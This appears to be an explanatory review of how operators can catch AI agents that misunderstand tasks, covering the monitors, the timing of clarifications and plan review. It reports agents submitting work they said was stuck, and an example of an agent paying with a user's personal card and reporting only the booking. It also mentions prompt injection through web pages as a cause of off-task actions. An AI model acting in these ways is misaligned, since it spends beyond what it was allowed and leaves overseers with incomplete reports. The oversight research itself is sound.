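In ordinary work, most actions are on-task. If 1 action in 50 were off-task and the error rates stayed the same, DeAction would raise about 15 correct alarms and 67 false ones in 1,000 actions, so under 20% of its alarms would be correct. False alarms do less harm here than in a system that stops the run, because the agent can revise the action and continue. In live tests, DeAction flagged 16% of steps, and the agents eventually replaced 78% of those actions with ones it accepted. The agents' success rates on ordinary tasks changed only slightly, falling from 42.9% to 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rising from 26.0% to 30.7%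 for OpenAI's computer-use agent. The checks took about a quarter of the time per step.

More than half of the off-task actions came from malicious instructions planted in web pages or pop-ups, and these were the easiest to detect. Deviations that arose within the agent were harder to detect. The researchers created some of these by inserting an unrelated goal, such as deleting a file, into an otherwise normal run. Even these are easier to notice than most misunderstandings, because an agent that misreads a request usually still takes actions related to the task.

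The definition of an on-task action also allows any reasonable interpretation of the task. Infinite scroll is a plausible way to help visitors get through a long list of memes, so DeAction could well approve it. DeAction's prediction of what an action will do may be more useful to an operator than its verdict, because a developer who reads "new memes will load as the visitor scrolls" can object even if DeAction approves the action.

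### When an agent notes a conflict and carries on

An agent shows *strained coherence* when it explicitly mentions a conflict and then acts as though the conflict were settled, without resolving it. Gathering more evidence, arguing for one side, or changing the plan to fit both sides would count as resolving it. Choosing an uncertain option because it is the best one available doesn't count as strained coherence.

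In one example from Pandya and colleagues, the agent had to work out from data which variables influence which others, knowing that nothing influences the variable U. Its program returned two arrows pointing into U. The agent wrote that this "contradicts the constraint that U has no parents" and reversed both arrows without investigating why the data had produced them. The result satisfied the constraint, but the run failed.

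Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched 44 Terminal-Bench runs by the model Qwen3.5-35B for such passages. Of the 16 runs it flagged, 15 failed (94%), compared with 13 of the 28 it did not flag (46%). Counting words such as "however" and "contradicts" worked almost as well. Of the 16 runs with the most of these words, 14 failed.

The results were weaker for a second model, Gemma4-31B. Its flagged runs failed 75% of the time and its unflagged runs 55%, a difference that could be due to chance. The logs for 13 of the 43 Gemma runs contained no reasoning to search. Nobody has checked by hand how many of the flagged passages fit the definition, so the detector may also be flagging other things, such as long deliberation on hard tasks.

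The first flag in a failed run typically came with nine steps left for Qwen and five for Gemma. The detector processed the whole log, so its flags could take into account whether the agent later resolved the conflict. A live version would have to wait for that information or predict it.

Each flag quotes the conflict and the action that followed, which is more useful than a risk score because an operator can see at once which requirement is in question. But the detector can only flag a conflict that the agent noticed and wrote down. In the data-science experiments, agents' notes hardly ever mentioned that the scoring rule was missing, so the detector would have had little to find. Gill and colleagues left the agents' reasoning out of their predictor because in their tests it added nothing to what the actions and results already showed.

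### What the files an agent opens can show

An observer can also look at where in a project the agent is working. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) present TrajEval, which compares an agent's steps with a *reference patch*, a known correct fix. It measures separately which files the agent opened, which functions it read, and which functions it edited. For the files,

precision = files opened that the patch changes / all files opened

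recall = files opened that the patch changes / all files the patch changes

Suppose the patch changes one file and the agent opens eight, including that one. Recall is then 1 and precision is 1/8, or 0.125. Three agent systems working on real software problems had similarly low average precision for files, 0.08 to 0.12, while recall was 0.72 to 0.78. Agents opened 8 to 12 times as many files as the fix required, so opening an unrelated file is almost no evidence that an agent has misunderstood the task.

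Editing the wrong function is a better sign that an agent has gone wrong. Kim and colleagues looked at 350 problems that at least two models had solved, and in 93.7% of them the successful fixes changed exactly the same functions. In 20.9% of GPT-5's failures under one harness, the agent read the right code but made its changes elsewhere. An operator who knows the project could notice this from the name of the edited function.

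However, most failures of the stronger models did not show up this way. With GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and three Qwen models under two harnesses, agents edited the right functions but still produced a wrong fix in 60% to 69% of failed runs. On a second benchmark, with projects in four programming languages, this share was 21% to 33% under one of those harnesses, because agents more often failed to find the right code.

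Some runs failed for reasons other than a wrong idea of the fix, even though the agent had found the right code. Under one harness, in 39.7% of the failures where the agent had found the right code, it then overwrote its own work or kept changing it without settling on anything. In five runs it wrote exactly the reference fix and later destroyed it. All five fixes passed the tests when the researchers restored them, so saving a working version would have helped more than asking the user anything.

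TrajEval can't monitor live work because it needs the correct fix, which nobody has yet. As a substitute for the fix, Kim and colleagues used the files that at least three of six other models had opened while working on the same problem. The correct fix changed about half of those files. When GPT-5 opened one of them, it got a message that the file was relevant. With these messages, GPT-5 solved 69.0% of the problems, up from 66.0% without them, but the gain could be due to chance.

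If models agree on where to make a change, it may belong there, but the location of an edit doesn't show which interpretation an agent has chosen. On the meme page, an agent could add either numbered pages or infinite scroll by editing the same list component, and the developer would have to read the new code to tell which one it had added.

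## When a clarification still helps

An early alarm or question is useful only if the operator's answer can still change the result. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how long an answer stays useful by giving agents the missing information at a chosen point in the run, whether or not the agents had noticed that anything was missing.

### An experiment on the timing of answers

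Gulati and colleagues at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers used 84 task variants whose instructions each left out information about the goal, which data to use, a constraint, or the background context. The variants came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that use software tools, TheAgentCompany has office work in a simulated company, and SWE-Bench Pro has repairs to real software. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted variants from all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only those from MCP-Atlas.

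The researchers measured how many actions each model needed when it had the full instruction. In the main experiment, a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions. In two comparison conditions, the agent had the information from the start or never got it. The agents could not ask for the information. Each made three attempts, and a case counted as a success if at least one attempt worked, so an operator who runs a task once should expect a lower success rate.

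One task asked for data in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis. The user wanted CSV, but models that weren't told this produced JSON, a format meant mainly for programs. An agent given this detail 10% of the way through the task wrote CSV from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

### Why an answer loses value

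Gulati and colleagues explain the loss with an upper bound on the value of information (VOI):

VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(*t*))

VOI(*t*) is how much an answer at time *t* raises the chance of success, so VOI(0) is the gain from an answer at the start. C(*t*) is the *commitment*, the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information.

Suppose that knowing the format from the start would raise the chance of success from 40% to 80%, so VOI(0) is 40 percentage points. In its first five actions, the agent lists the files, reads the data, and takes three steps toward a JSON file, so C is 3/5, or 0.6. An answer at this point can add at most 40 × 0.4 = 16 points, raising the chance of success to 56%.

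If an agent's first action depends on the missing goal, C is 1 after that action, and the bound implies that an answer can't help, even though in practice the agent could just redo the action. Defining C with the number of actions in the whole run as the divisor would avoid this. The bound also assumes that the agent can't undo committed work, which is true of a sent email but not of most file edits.

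The researchers expected C to rise quickly when the goal was missing, because the goal shapes nearly everything that follows, and more slowly when an input was missing, because that affects only the steps that use the data. They did not measure C, so their experiment tests these expectations about timing but not the bound.

### How fast the value fell

The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

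| When the missing information arrived | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, input | SWE-Bench Pro, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
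| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

On the short tool-use tasks, where runs took 6 to 20 actions, learning the goal 10% of the way through (after the first or second action) was almost as good as having a complete instruction. By 30%, three-quarters of the benefit was gone, and from 70% on, the answer made no difference.

Success fell more gradually when the input was missing, and Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers supplying it stay useful until about the middle of the run. That conclusion is too generous, because knowing the input from the start raised success by 0.24, while learning it 30% or 50% of the way through raised it by only 0.03, or about one case in 28. An answer at 30% provided a smaller share of the possible benefit for a missing input than for a missing goal.

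In the paper's SWE-Bench Pro results, even an answer given 90% of the way through a task beat no answer for all four kinds of information. For goals, the score was 0.71 with the late answer and 0.46 without one. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which states that any kind of clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking. The main support for that claim is the input column for MCP-Atlas, where an answer at 90% scored 0.25 and no answer scored 0.33, a difference of two or three cases.

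Late answers may have done better on software repairs because an agent can rewrite code it has already written. But part of the difference comes from the method. Some of these tasks took a fully informed agent only one action, so all five messages arrived after that action, and the late answers came at the same point as the early ones. An agent that lacks information may also work for longer than an informed one, so the 90% mark may come well before the end of its run.

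The groups are small, and the steep curve for goals rests on 18 combinations of task and model. In significance tests, the researchers found a reliable benefit only for goals and constraints that were essential to success, and only for answers given up to the 30% point. TheAgentCompany adds little evidence, because agents with complete instructions still succeeded in at most 29% of cases.

Gulati and colleagues also argue that the best time for an answer depends mainly on the task, not the model, because the models' scores across tasks were correlated. But the scores of two models that do poorly on the same tasks would be correlated even if timing had no effect.

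A late answer can waste work even when the agent still succeeds. On TheAgentCompany, actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken made up 0% of the work before the answer when it came 10% of the way through the task, and 21.7% when it came 90% of the way through. On SWE-Bench Pro, the number of such actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. These figures somewhat overstate the waste, since they include exploration that may have taught the agent something useful.

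### Questions before coding and questions during it

In ordinary work, the agent has to get the missing information by asking. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SWE-Clar* with more recent models on 100 tasks based on software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. A language model played the client, and a second one checked its replies. The agent could read the project's files and ask any number of questions, then had to build the software without further contact.

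GPT-6 Astra delivered software that passed every test in 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 in 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 60%. The differences between these three could be due to chance. The researchers also ran two cheaper models under other conditions:

| What the agent could learn from the client | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 5% |
| Answers to questions before or during coding | 26% | 13% |
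| Answers to questions before coding only | 49% | 39% |
| All requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Both models did much better when they had to finish asking questions before writing any code than when they could ask throughout, even though asking throughout gave them more chances. They also explained the client's requirements more accurately. Li and colleagues suggest that agents that could ask throughout mixed up new answers with assumptions they had already built into the code. Another possible reason is that these agents asked too little before starting because they could always ask later. Gulati and colleagues fixed when each answer arrived, but here the agents chose when to ask, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of different questions.

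Even when agents had to ask questions before coding, they stopped asking too soon. In typical conversations, the nine models had fully learned only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements when they chose to start coding. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, on average 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. The rest came up later, and a rule against questions during coding would have excluded them.

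### When agents ask

Gulati and colleagues ran another 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, in which agents could ask a simulated user for the missing information.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | None |

The agents chose when to ask, but their instructions warned that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. Without those instructions, they would probably have asked even less.

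Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asked at the best time, but their estimate of the best time to ask about goals comes mostly from the short MCP-Atlas tasks. On TheAgentCompany, where these sessions took place, the timing of an answer about the goal made no clear difference. Asking more often wasn't associated with success either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 completed 3%.

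An agent can also ask too early to know what it needs. In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 database tasks with several gaps each. It asked about 61% of the gaps when it had access to the database and its documentation, but only 11% when it had just the task description. It usually had to find the relevant table or business rule before it could see that a definition was missing. Contradictions were an exception, because the task description often contained both conflicting statements.

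These results favor asking after the agent has looked around but before it builds anything. On the short MCP-Atlas tasks, that would leave almost no time to explore, because an answer about the goal had lost most of its value by 30% of the run. But reading files doesn't commit an agent to much, so it could explore for longer without losing the benefit of an answer. The percentage of the run completed is a poor guide to when to ask, because it counts reading and building actions alike.

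Such a percentage is also hard for an operator to apply because runs vary so much in length. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a prompt to Claude Code sets off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred, so ten percent of a run is about one action on average but can be ten or more.

Newer models have improved on HiL-Bench. In April 2026, the four models tested completed 86% to 91% of the database tasks when they had all the information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for it. On software tasks, the best completion rate when models had to ask was 9%. The best score for question quality, which combines precision and recall, was 57.5 out of 100. Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark, now lists scores of 79.67 for Muse Wonder 1.0 and 65.32 for GPT-6 Astra. Both are higher than the best April results for question quality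 and for completing tasks when models had to ask.

Figures from everyday use are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used Claude to analyze 500,000 Claude Code sessions, found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software vendor, Claude Code asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted in 7.1%. But in the public coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, developers interrupted the agent more often than it asked for clarification. The two studies used different samples and may have counted different things as clarification.

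Anthropic also sorted the reasons why Claude Code stopped:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one in eight of Claude's stops was explicitly about an unclear request, though offering a choice between approaches can also reveal that the person and Claude understand the task differently. Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

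An agent can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply, as OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can do in Codex. In terms of the bound, this work doesn't reduce the value of the answer. On the meme page, the agent could improve the images while it waited to hear whether the developer wanted numbered pages. This works only if the agent can tell which parts of the task depend on the answer.

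### Answers the operator doesn't have

Asking early doesn't help if the operator can't answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that most timed-out payments have gone through, so a retry would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this and, if asked about the retry module, would probably confirm the request.

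In 100 real coding sessions, Liu and colleagues found that 56% of the first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from the project, and for those, reading the logs or code would have been better than asking. The researchers then built 64 tasks in which the simulated user doesn't know some of the requirements but the agent can discover all of them. The success rates of eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the user's partial instruction than with a complete one. Most failures happened because the model overlooked evidence in the project or didn't use it.

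Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions people can answer when they report software bugs. Someone can say what web address appears in an error message, but usually not what went wrong in the program's internal error handling. Asking more questions often didn't improve the results. A small model that they trained to ask relevant, answerable questions helped an agent fix as many bugs as GPT-5's questions did, while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The experiments used a simulated user with the full bug report, and the researchers counted a question as answerable if the report contained the answer. Real users may know more or less than the report contains.

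### What a question shows about the agent's reading

An agent that asks the developer to choose between numbered pages and infinite scroll may not have committed to either. But some questions show that the agent has already chosen. If it asks, "How many memes should load each time the visitor reaches the bottom?", it is planning infinite scroll, because an agent that meant to build numbered pages would hardly ever ask that. A developer who wants numbered pages should say so instead of just giving a number.

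Many questions don't show whether an agent has understood the task. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examines a long project in which people used coding agents to speed up low-level code. It counts 35 structured questions from Claude Code, 24 of which included an option to accept the current state or stop. An agent that asks whether it has done enough may understand the task, or may have misread it from the start.

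An agent's silence is weaker evidence than a question, and how weak depends on the model. Suppose 10% of tasks have an unclear target. At the rates Stoisser and colleagues measured with a cautious prompt, silence from GPT-5.4 would lower the chance of an unclear target only to about 7%, while silence from Gemini 3.1 Pro would lower it to under 1%. In either case, the operator still wouldn't know how the agent had interpreted the target.

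One experiment suggests that an agent can judge when it doesn't need to ask for clarification. Vaughan (2026) summarizes a test by Edwards and Schuster of a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which asked questions on 68.8% of underspecified software tasks. It solved 76.92% of the tasks on which it asked nothing, almost the same as a baseline that never asked, which solved 77.56% of them. The baseline solved only about 55% of all the tasks, so the system had mostly skipped asking where the missing details mattered less.

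HiL-Bench found the opposite on software tasks. The April models asked about only 24% to 36% of the gaps, even though one unresolved gap was enough to fail a task. Agents that didn't ask weren't always confident, either. In 45% of the Claude Opus 4.6 failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

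Software can look for a gap without relying on the agent to notice it. ClarifyGPT, an earlier method, has a model write several programs for the same request and asks a question when they behave differently. If one program makes numbered pages and another makes infinite scroll, the request probably allows both. According to *CONTRA* (2026), this method asks many unnecessary questions, while agents that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary ones. *CONTRA* presents a method that filters the questions, and reports that this method found more of the necessary ones than Claude Code or OpenHands did with the same underlying model.

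An operator who gets no question can ask the agent to explain the requirements. Li and colleagues did this in a separate run that started from the same conversation as the coding run. Across the nine models, the software met 86% to 91% of the requirements that the agent had explained correctly and 34% to 68% of those it had explained wrongly. A wrong explanation is therefore a warning that the software may fail the requirement, but a weak one for the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra. That model explained 19 of 512 requirements wrongly, and its software failed 6 of those (a precision of 32%). The software also failed about 51 requirements that the model had explained correctly or only in part, so wrong explanations identified about 11% of all failures (a recall of about 11%).

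Most of those failures followed a correct explanation, so many were probably coding errors rather than misunderstandings of the request. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should reject malformed data, then wrote code that converted the data to an empty list and accepted it.

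## Reviewing a plan before the agent acts

Instead of waiting for a question, an operator can ask the agent for a written plan and read, edit or approve it before the agent acts. This is called *plan review*. The timing is good because the agent has usually looked at the files by then but hasn't built anything. Plan review helps only if the operator notices the mismatch in the plan and the agent then follows the approved plan, and experiments have found problems with both.

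### Plan review in Claude Code and Magentic-UI

Claude Code has a plan mode, which a developer can turn on with a keyboard shortcut or by typing `/plan` before a request. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, the agent then reads files, runs commands to explore the project, and writes a plan. In most kinds of session, it can't edit the source code until the developer approves. The developer can change the plan in a text editor and has three main options:

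- approve the plan and let the agent work in auto mode, where a second model reviews its actions in place of the developer
- approve the plan but review each edit
- tell the agent what to change, in which case it keeps planning

Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, so a developer who chooses it is less likely to learn later about a gap in the request. The second model blocks actions that go beyond the request but, like DeAction, could well allow actions based on a plausible misreading of it.

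A developer can approve a plan by accident. Pressing Shift+Tab normally takes the developer out of plan mode, but while the agent is waiting for approval, it approves the plan. A developer who presses it to back out has made a mode error, like a pilot who overlooks the mode on the display.

Magentic-UI is a research prototype from Microsoft that works mainly on websites. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe in *Magentic-UI* how its lead agent first decides whether the request is clear, and asks a question if it isn't. The agent then writes a plan, listing its steps in plain sentences. The user can edit the plan directly or ask for changes in the chat, and the agent starts only when the user accepts it. If the plan later proves inadequate, for example because a website is down, the agent can write a new one with the user's permission, according to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI,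 an experimental human-centered web agent*. The agent also asks before taking actions that may be irreversible.

Mozannar and colleagues expect plan review to help even when a request is clear. For example, an agent asked to buy a charger for a Surface laptop might plan to search Amazon, while the user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells it. Reviewing the plan lets the user correct the source before the agent starts looking.

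Twelve people tried the system for an hour each. They often edited plans before the agent started, usually to add preferences. Several found that the agent followed its plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it hadn't taken up their changes. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. While the agent was looking up prices, one participant noticed that it had assumed they didn't live in Washington State. A planned step such as "find the ticket prices" wouldn't have revealed this assumption. Five participants wanted the agent to ask more questions when a request was underspecified.

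Mozannar and colleagues also report that help from a simulated user raised the agent's success rate on a set of research questions from 30.3% to 51.9%. That gain reflects more than plan review, because the simulated user had a human-written solution plan for each question, could help when the agent got stuck, and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks.

### Plausible plans that people trusted

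*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review with 248 people and an agent that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. Each person worked through six everyday tasks in a simulation. About half could edit the agent's plans, and the rest had to accept them. Within each half, some people could check and correct every action, while others had to let the agent run, which made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

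Each plan had numbered main steps with details underneath, and the agent turned each main step into exactly one action. Participants learned this rule in a tutorial. The researchers chose three tasks for which the language model's own plan was faulty, rather than planting faults themselves.

The ranges below cover both people who could check individual actions and people who couldn't. The second column covers only people who had to accept the original plan. He et al. rated the plans from 1 to 5.

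| Task and original plan | Trusted the plan | Plan rating, original → editable | Correct result, plan fixed | Correct result, plan editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades; both in one main step | 80–89% | 2.0 → 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10–13% |
| Credit card payment; no step to look up the full card number | 79–89% | 3.0 → 2.9 | 72–78% | 66–75% |
| TV repair booking; a superfluous last step | 90–97% | 3.0 → 2.7–2.9 | 42–44% | 36–52% |
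| Alarms; correct | 94–97% | 5.0 → 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Flights; correct | 84–87% | 5.0 → 4.6–4.8 | 91–98% | 90–92% |
| Trip to Japan; correct | 81% | 5.0 → 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% | 3–22% |

People trusted plausible plans that were wrong. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, on average about 87% trusted the faulty ones and about 87% trusted the correct ones, so their trust was almost useless for judging whether a plan was sound. Some of this trust was reasonable, because they were asked whether the plan could lead to a correct outcome, and the credit card plan usually did. The currency plan never did unless someone edited it, yet at least 80% trusted it.

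The currency plan also shows why such faults are hard to see. Its text mentioned both trades, so a reader who compared it with the request would have found nothing missing. But because both trades were in one main step, the agent made only the first. The remedy was to split the step in two, but only about 14 of the 121 people who could do that ended up with both trades. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

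Editing made other plans worse. The average rating fell for the TV repair and for all three plans that had been correct. The share of correct results also fell for the alarms. People who could edit reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. They were less confident about the plans but were no better at telling sound ones from faulty ones.

A correct plan doesn't guarantee a correct result. The plan for the trip to Japan included asking the user to choose an itinerary, but when nobody was checking the agent's actions, it chose one itself, often one that didn't fit the request. Only 3% to 6% of results were correct without checking, compared with 22% to 23% when people could check each action. Across all tasks, about a third of the top-rated plans still led to a wrong result.

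Newer models would probably write better plans and carry them out more reliably than GPT-3.5-turbo, but that wouldn't make people better at spotting wrong plans. Unlike in ordinary use, the participants also worked from a task someone else had written. An operator might more easily notice that a plan is wrong when the task is something they want done themselves.

Explaining what is wrong with a plan can help people judge it. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. On average, they judged 1.52 out of 2 plans correctly when they saw only GPT-4o's plans, and 1.76 when they also saw explanations. But the explanations stated whether the plan was wrong and why, for example that the robot had left a ball behind. Writing such an explanation for a misread request requires knowing what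 the operator wanted. When people could instead have the model revise its plan, their average score was 1.38 and they trusted the planner slightly more, though both differences could be due to chance.

Reading a plan, like reading a list of files to be deleted, is worth the time only if the operator is likely enough to notice a problem. Suppose that 1 plan in 5 misunderstands the task, redoing the work takes 30 minutes, and reading the plan takes 2. An operator who notices half of the misunderstandings saves 3 minutes of rework per plan on average, which is more than the review takes. One who notices only 12%, roughly the share who fixed the currency plan, saves about 43 seconds and loses time overall.

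### How far an approved plan governs the work

An operator may approve a plan that matches what they meant and still see the agent do something else, because a plan is usually only text in the model's context and nothing forces the next action to follow it.

Many coding agents receive a standard plan for fixing bugs: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and check the fix. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured how closely four models followed this plan and several variations of it in 21,120 runs. Their score is

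compliance = (P × O × F)^(1/3)

where P is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, O is the share that it carried out in the planned order, and F falls below 1 if the agent adds phases of its own. In one run, the agent read the code, changed it and submitted the result without writing a test. It had completed two of the four phases, in the right order and with nothing added, so P and O are 0.5, F is 1, and compliance is 0.63.

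GPT-5 mini often skipped the plan's reproduction test on easy bugs. When the plan left that test out, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small wrote it anyway. When the plan moved the test to after the fix, Devstral-small still wrote it first. Some of these departures were sensible, and the plans were general workflows from the agents' developers, not plans that an operator had approved for one task. Even so, an operator who deletes a step can't assume the agent will leave it out.

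A plan may also lose influence as the work goes on. Liu and colleagues found that repeating the plan every five steps improved the success rates of the models they tested. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for the effect inside a model by replaying identical sequences of actions with and without the exchange that had produced the plan, and comparing the model's internal state before each action. For Llama-3.1-70B on simulated household tasks, the difference before the second action after the plan was about a quarter of the difference before the first. The first action may already have put part of the plan into effect, so the smaller difference doesn't prove that the model had abandoned the plan.

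Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, found that plans had a much stronger influence in newer models, at least on the next relevant action. They chose points in 160 tasks, mostly in customer service, where the agent could usefully look up either of two items first. They wrote pairs of plans that differed only in which item they put first. In a third condition, the agent had no plan.

On tasks for an online shop, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up A first in 90.9% of runs when the plan put A first, in 84.9% without a plan, and in 0.3% when the plan put B first. Two comparisons of these figures give very different impressions:

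effect of removing the A plan = 90.9 − 84.9 = 6.0 points

effect of switching from the B plan to the A plan = 90.9 − 0.3 = 90.6 points

In the first comparison, the plan seemed to have little effect because it specified what the agent would have done anyway. Li and colleagues use the term *default trap* for the mistake of concluding from that comparison alone that the plan hardly mattered. Switching the priority changed the choice by 67 to 99 points across the two models and three kinds of task in the main experiment.

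The agents' defaults could depend on something as trivial as the order of the records on a customer's account. In a follow-up, reversing that order shifted which record the agents looked up by 63 to 98 points when they had no plan. When they had a plan, they followed its priority almost every time, whichever order the records were in. In most of the customer-service comparisons, a single sentence stating the priority worked about as well as a full plan, so an operator who cares what the agent looks at first can often specify it in one sentence.

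However, the plan didn't fully control the agent's choices. In a Paris hotel-booking task, one plan put checking ratings first and the other put checking prices first. GPT-5.6 Luna checked prices first in all five runs, including the two with the ratings plan. On the more varied office and travel tasks, switching the priority changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's choice by only 33 points when it worked through whole tasks.

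Li and colleagues kept the plan in the agent's context throughout and measured only the first relevant lookup, so their results provide little evidence about what happens by the fortieth step. Following the plan also did not clearly help the agents finish. Their success rates with a plan ranged from 19.4 points lower to 8.3 points higher than without one, and none of the differences on the shop and airline tasks was clearly distinguishable from zero.

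The two sets of results are compatible if agents follow an explicit instruction about what to do next more readily than they notice that a familiar step is missing. In that case, an operator editing a plan should replace an unwanted step instead of just deleting it. The agent's first action at that step will then show whether it has adopted the change.

A plan also can't cover everything that happens after the operator approves it. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026), a position paper about how people and agents reach an understanding, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The agent finds that the company's payment account has expired, pays with the user's personal card, and reports only that it has booked the flight. A plan to find a flight and pay for it would have looked fine, and the agent would have followed it exactly. To prevent this, the agent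 has to check with the user when it discovers that the account has expired.

### Steps, assumptions, samples and questions

An agent can also present its understanding of a task in forms other than a list of steps. Long and Chilton describe a user at Columbia University in New York who asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight to the Washington area. The agent asks whether the user would accept a flight from LaGuardia to Reagan National that costs under $400 and leaves between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., and explains that LaGuardia is closer than JFK or Newark. The user answers, "JFK is fine if it saves at least $100."

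The agent had taken "convenient" to mean the nearest airport, while the user was willing to travel farther for a lower fare. Suppose a suitable flight costs $350 from LaGuardia and $230 from Kennedy, so the two readings would lead to different bookings. The table shows the same reading in four forms. The prices and all the wording except the question are invented.

| Form | What the agent shows | What the user can notice |
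|---|---|---|
| List of steps | Search for flights to Washington, choose an affordable and convenient one, book it | Nothing, because the steps repeat the words of the request |
| Assumptions | The user wants to leave from LaGuardia and will pay up to $400 | The restriction to one airport |
| Sample of the result | LaGuardia to Reagan National, 10 a.m., $350 | The airport and the fare, but not the cheaper flight from Kennedy |
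| Question with actual values | Would LaGuardia to Reagan National for under $400, between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., work? It's closer than Kennedy or Newark. | The restriction, the reason for it, and the airports it rules out |

The list of steps is the least useful for revealing a misunderstanding because it can repeat an ambiguity without resolving it, as a pilot does when reading back an ambiguous clearance word for word. More detail would help only if it addressed the point that the person and the agent might understand differently, such as the choice of airport. Five of the twelve people who tried Magentic-UI already found its plans wordy or thought they packed too much into one step.

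A list of assumptions exposes the mismatch only if the agent realizes that it is assuming something. The data-science agents that overlooked the missing scoring rule would probably have left it off such a list too. A list is also easy to approve without reading, whereas a question needs an answer. The question in the example works because, unlike "Do you have any preferences about the airport?", it shows the user both definite values and the alternatives that the agent has ruled out.

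Definite values don't help if they concern the wrong detail. On the meme page, an agent planning infinite scroll could ask whether 20 memes at a time is a good number. A developer who wants 20 memes per numbered page would say yes, and both would continue with different readings of "paginate". A sample would be the best of the four here. If the agent builds a rough version with placeholder pictures, the developer will see that the page numbers are missing, even if the agent never noticed that the word could mean two things. The sample has to include the part that differs, since a screenshot of the top of the page could look the same under both readings.

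A sample takes more work than a sentence, because the agent has to make part of the result before the operator approves anything. One web page or ten rows of a table take little extra work. For an action such as sending an email or making a payment, the agent can prepare the email or payment order and stop before sending it.

None of these studies compares the four forms directly. The closest evidence is in *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 regular users of AI agents reviewed finished runs. Some runs contained agent errors, and others went wrong because of an error in the prompt. Participants understood a run better and found more errors when they could see it as a diagram of connected steps than when they had only the prompt-based view. They succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence instead of relying on one.

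Plans in the same format might not help as much as diagrams of finished runs, because a plan shows only what the agent intends to do, not what it did. The finding about several sources is easier to apply. For the flight, the agent could show its rule next to real fares, with the $350 flight from LaGuardia marked as its choice and the $230 flight from Kennedy marked as excluded. The user would then see that the rule adds $120 to the fare, without having to think of Kennedy first.
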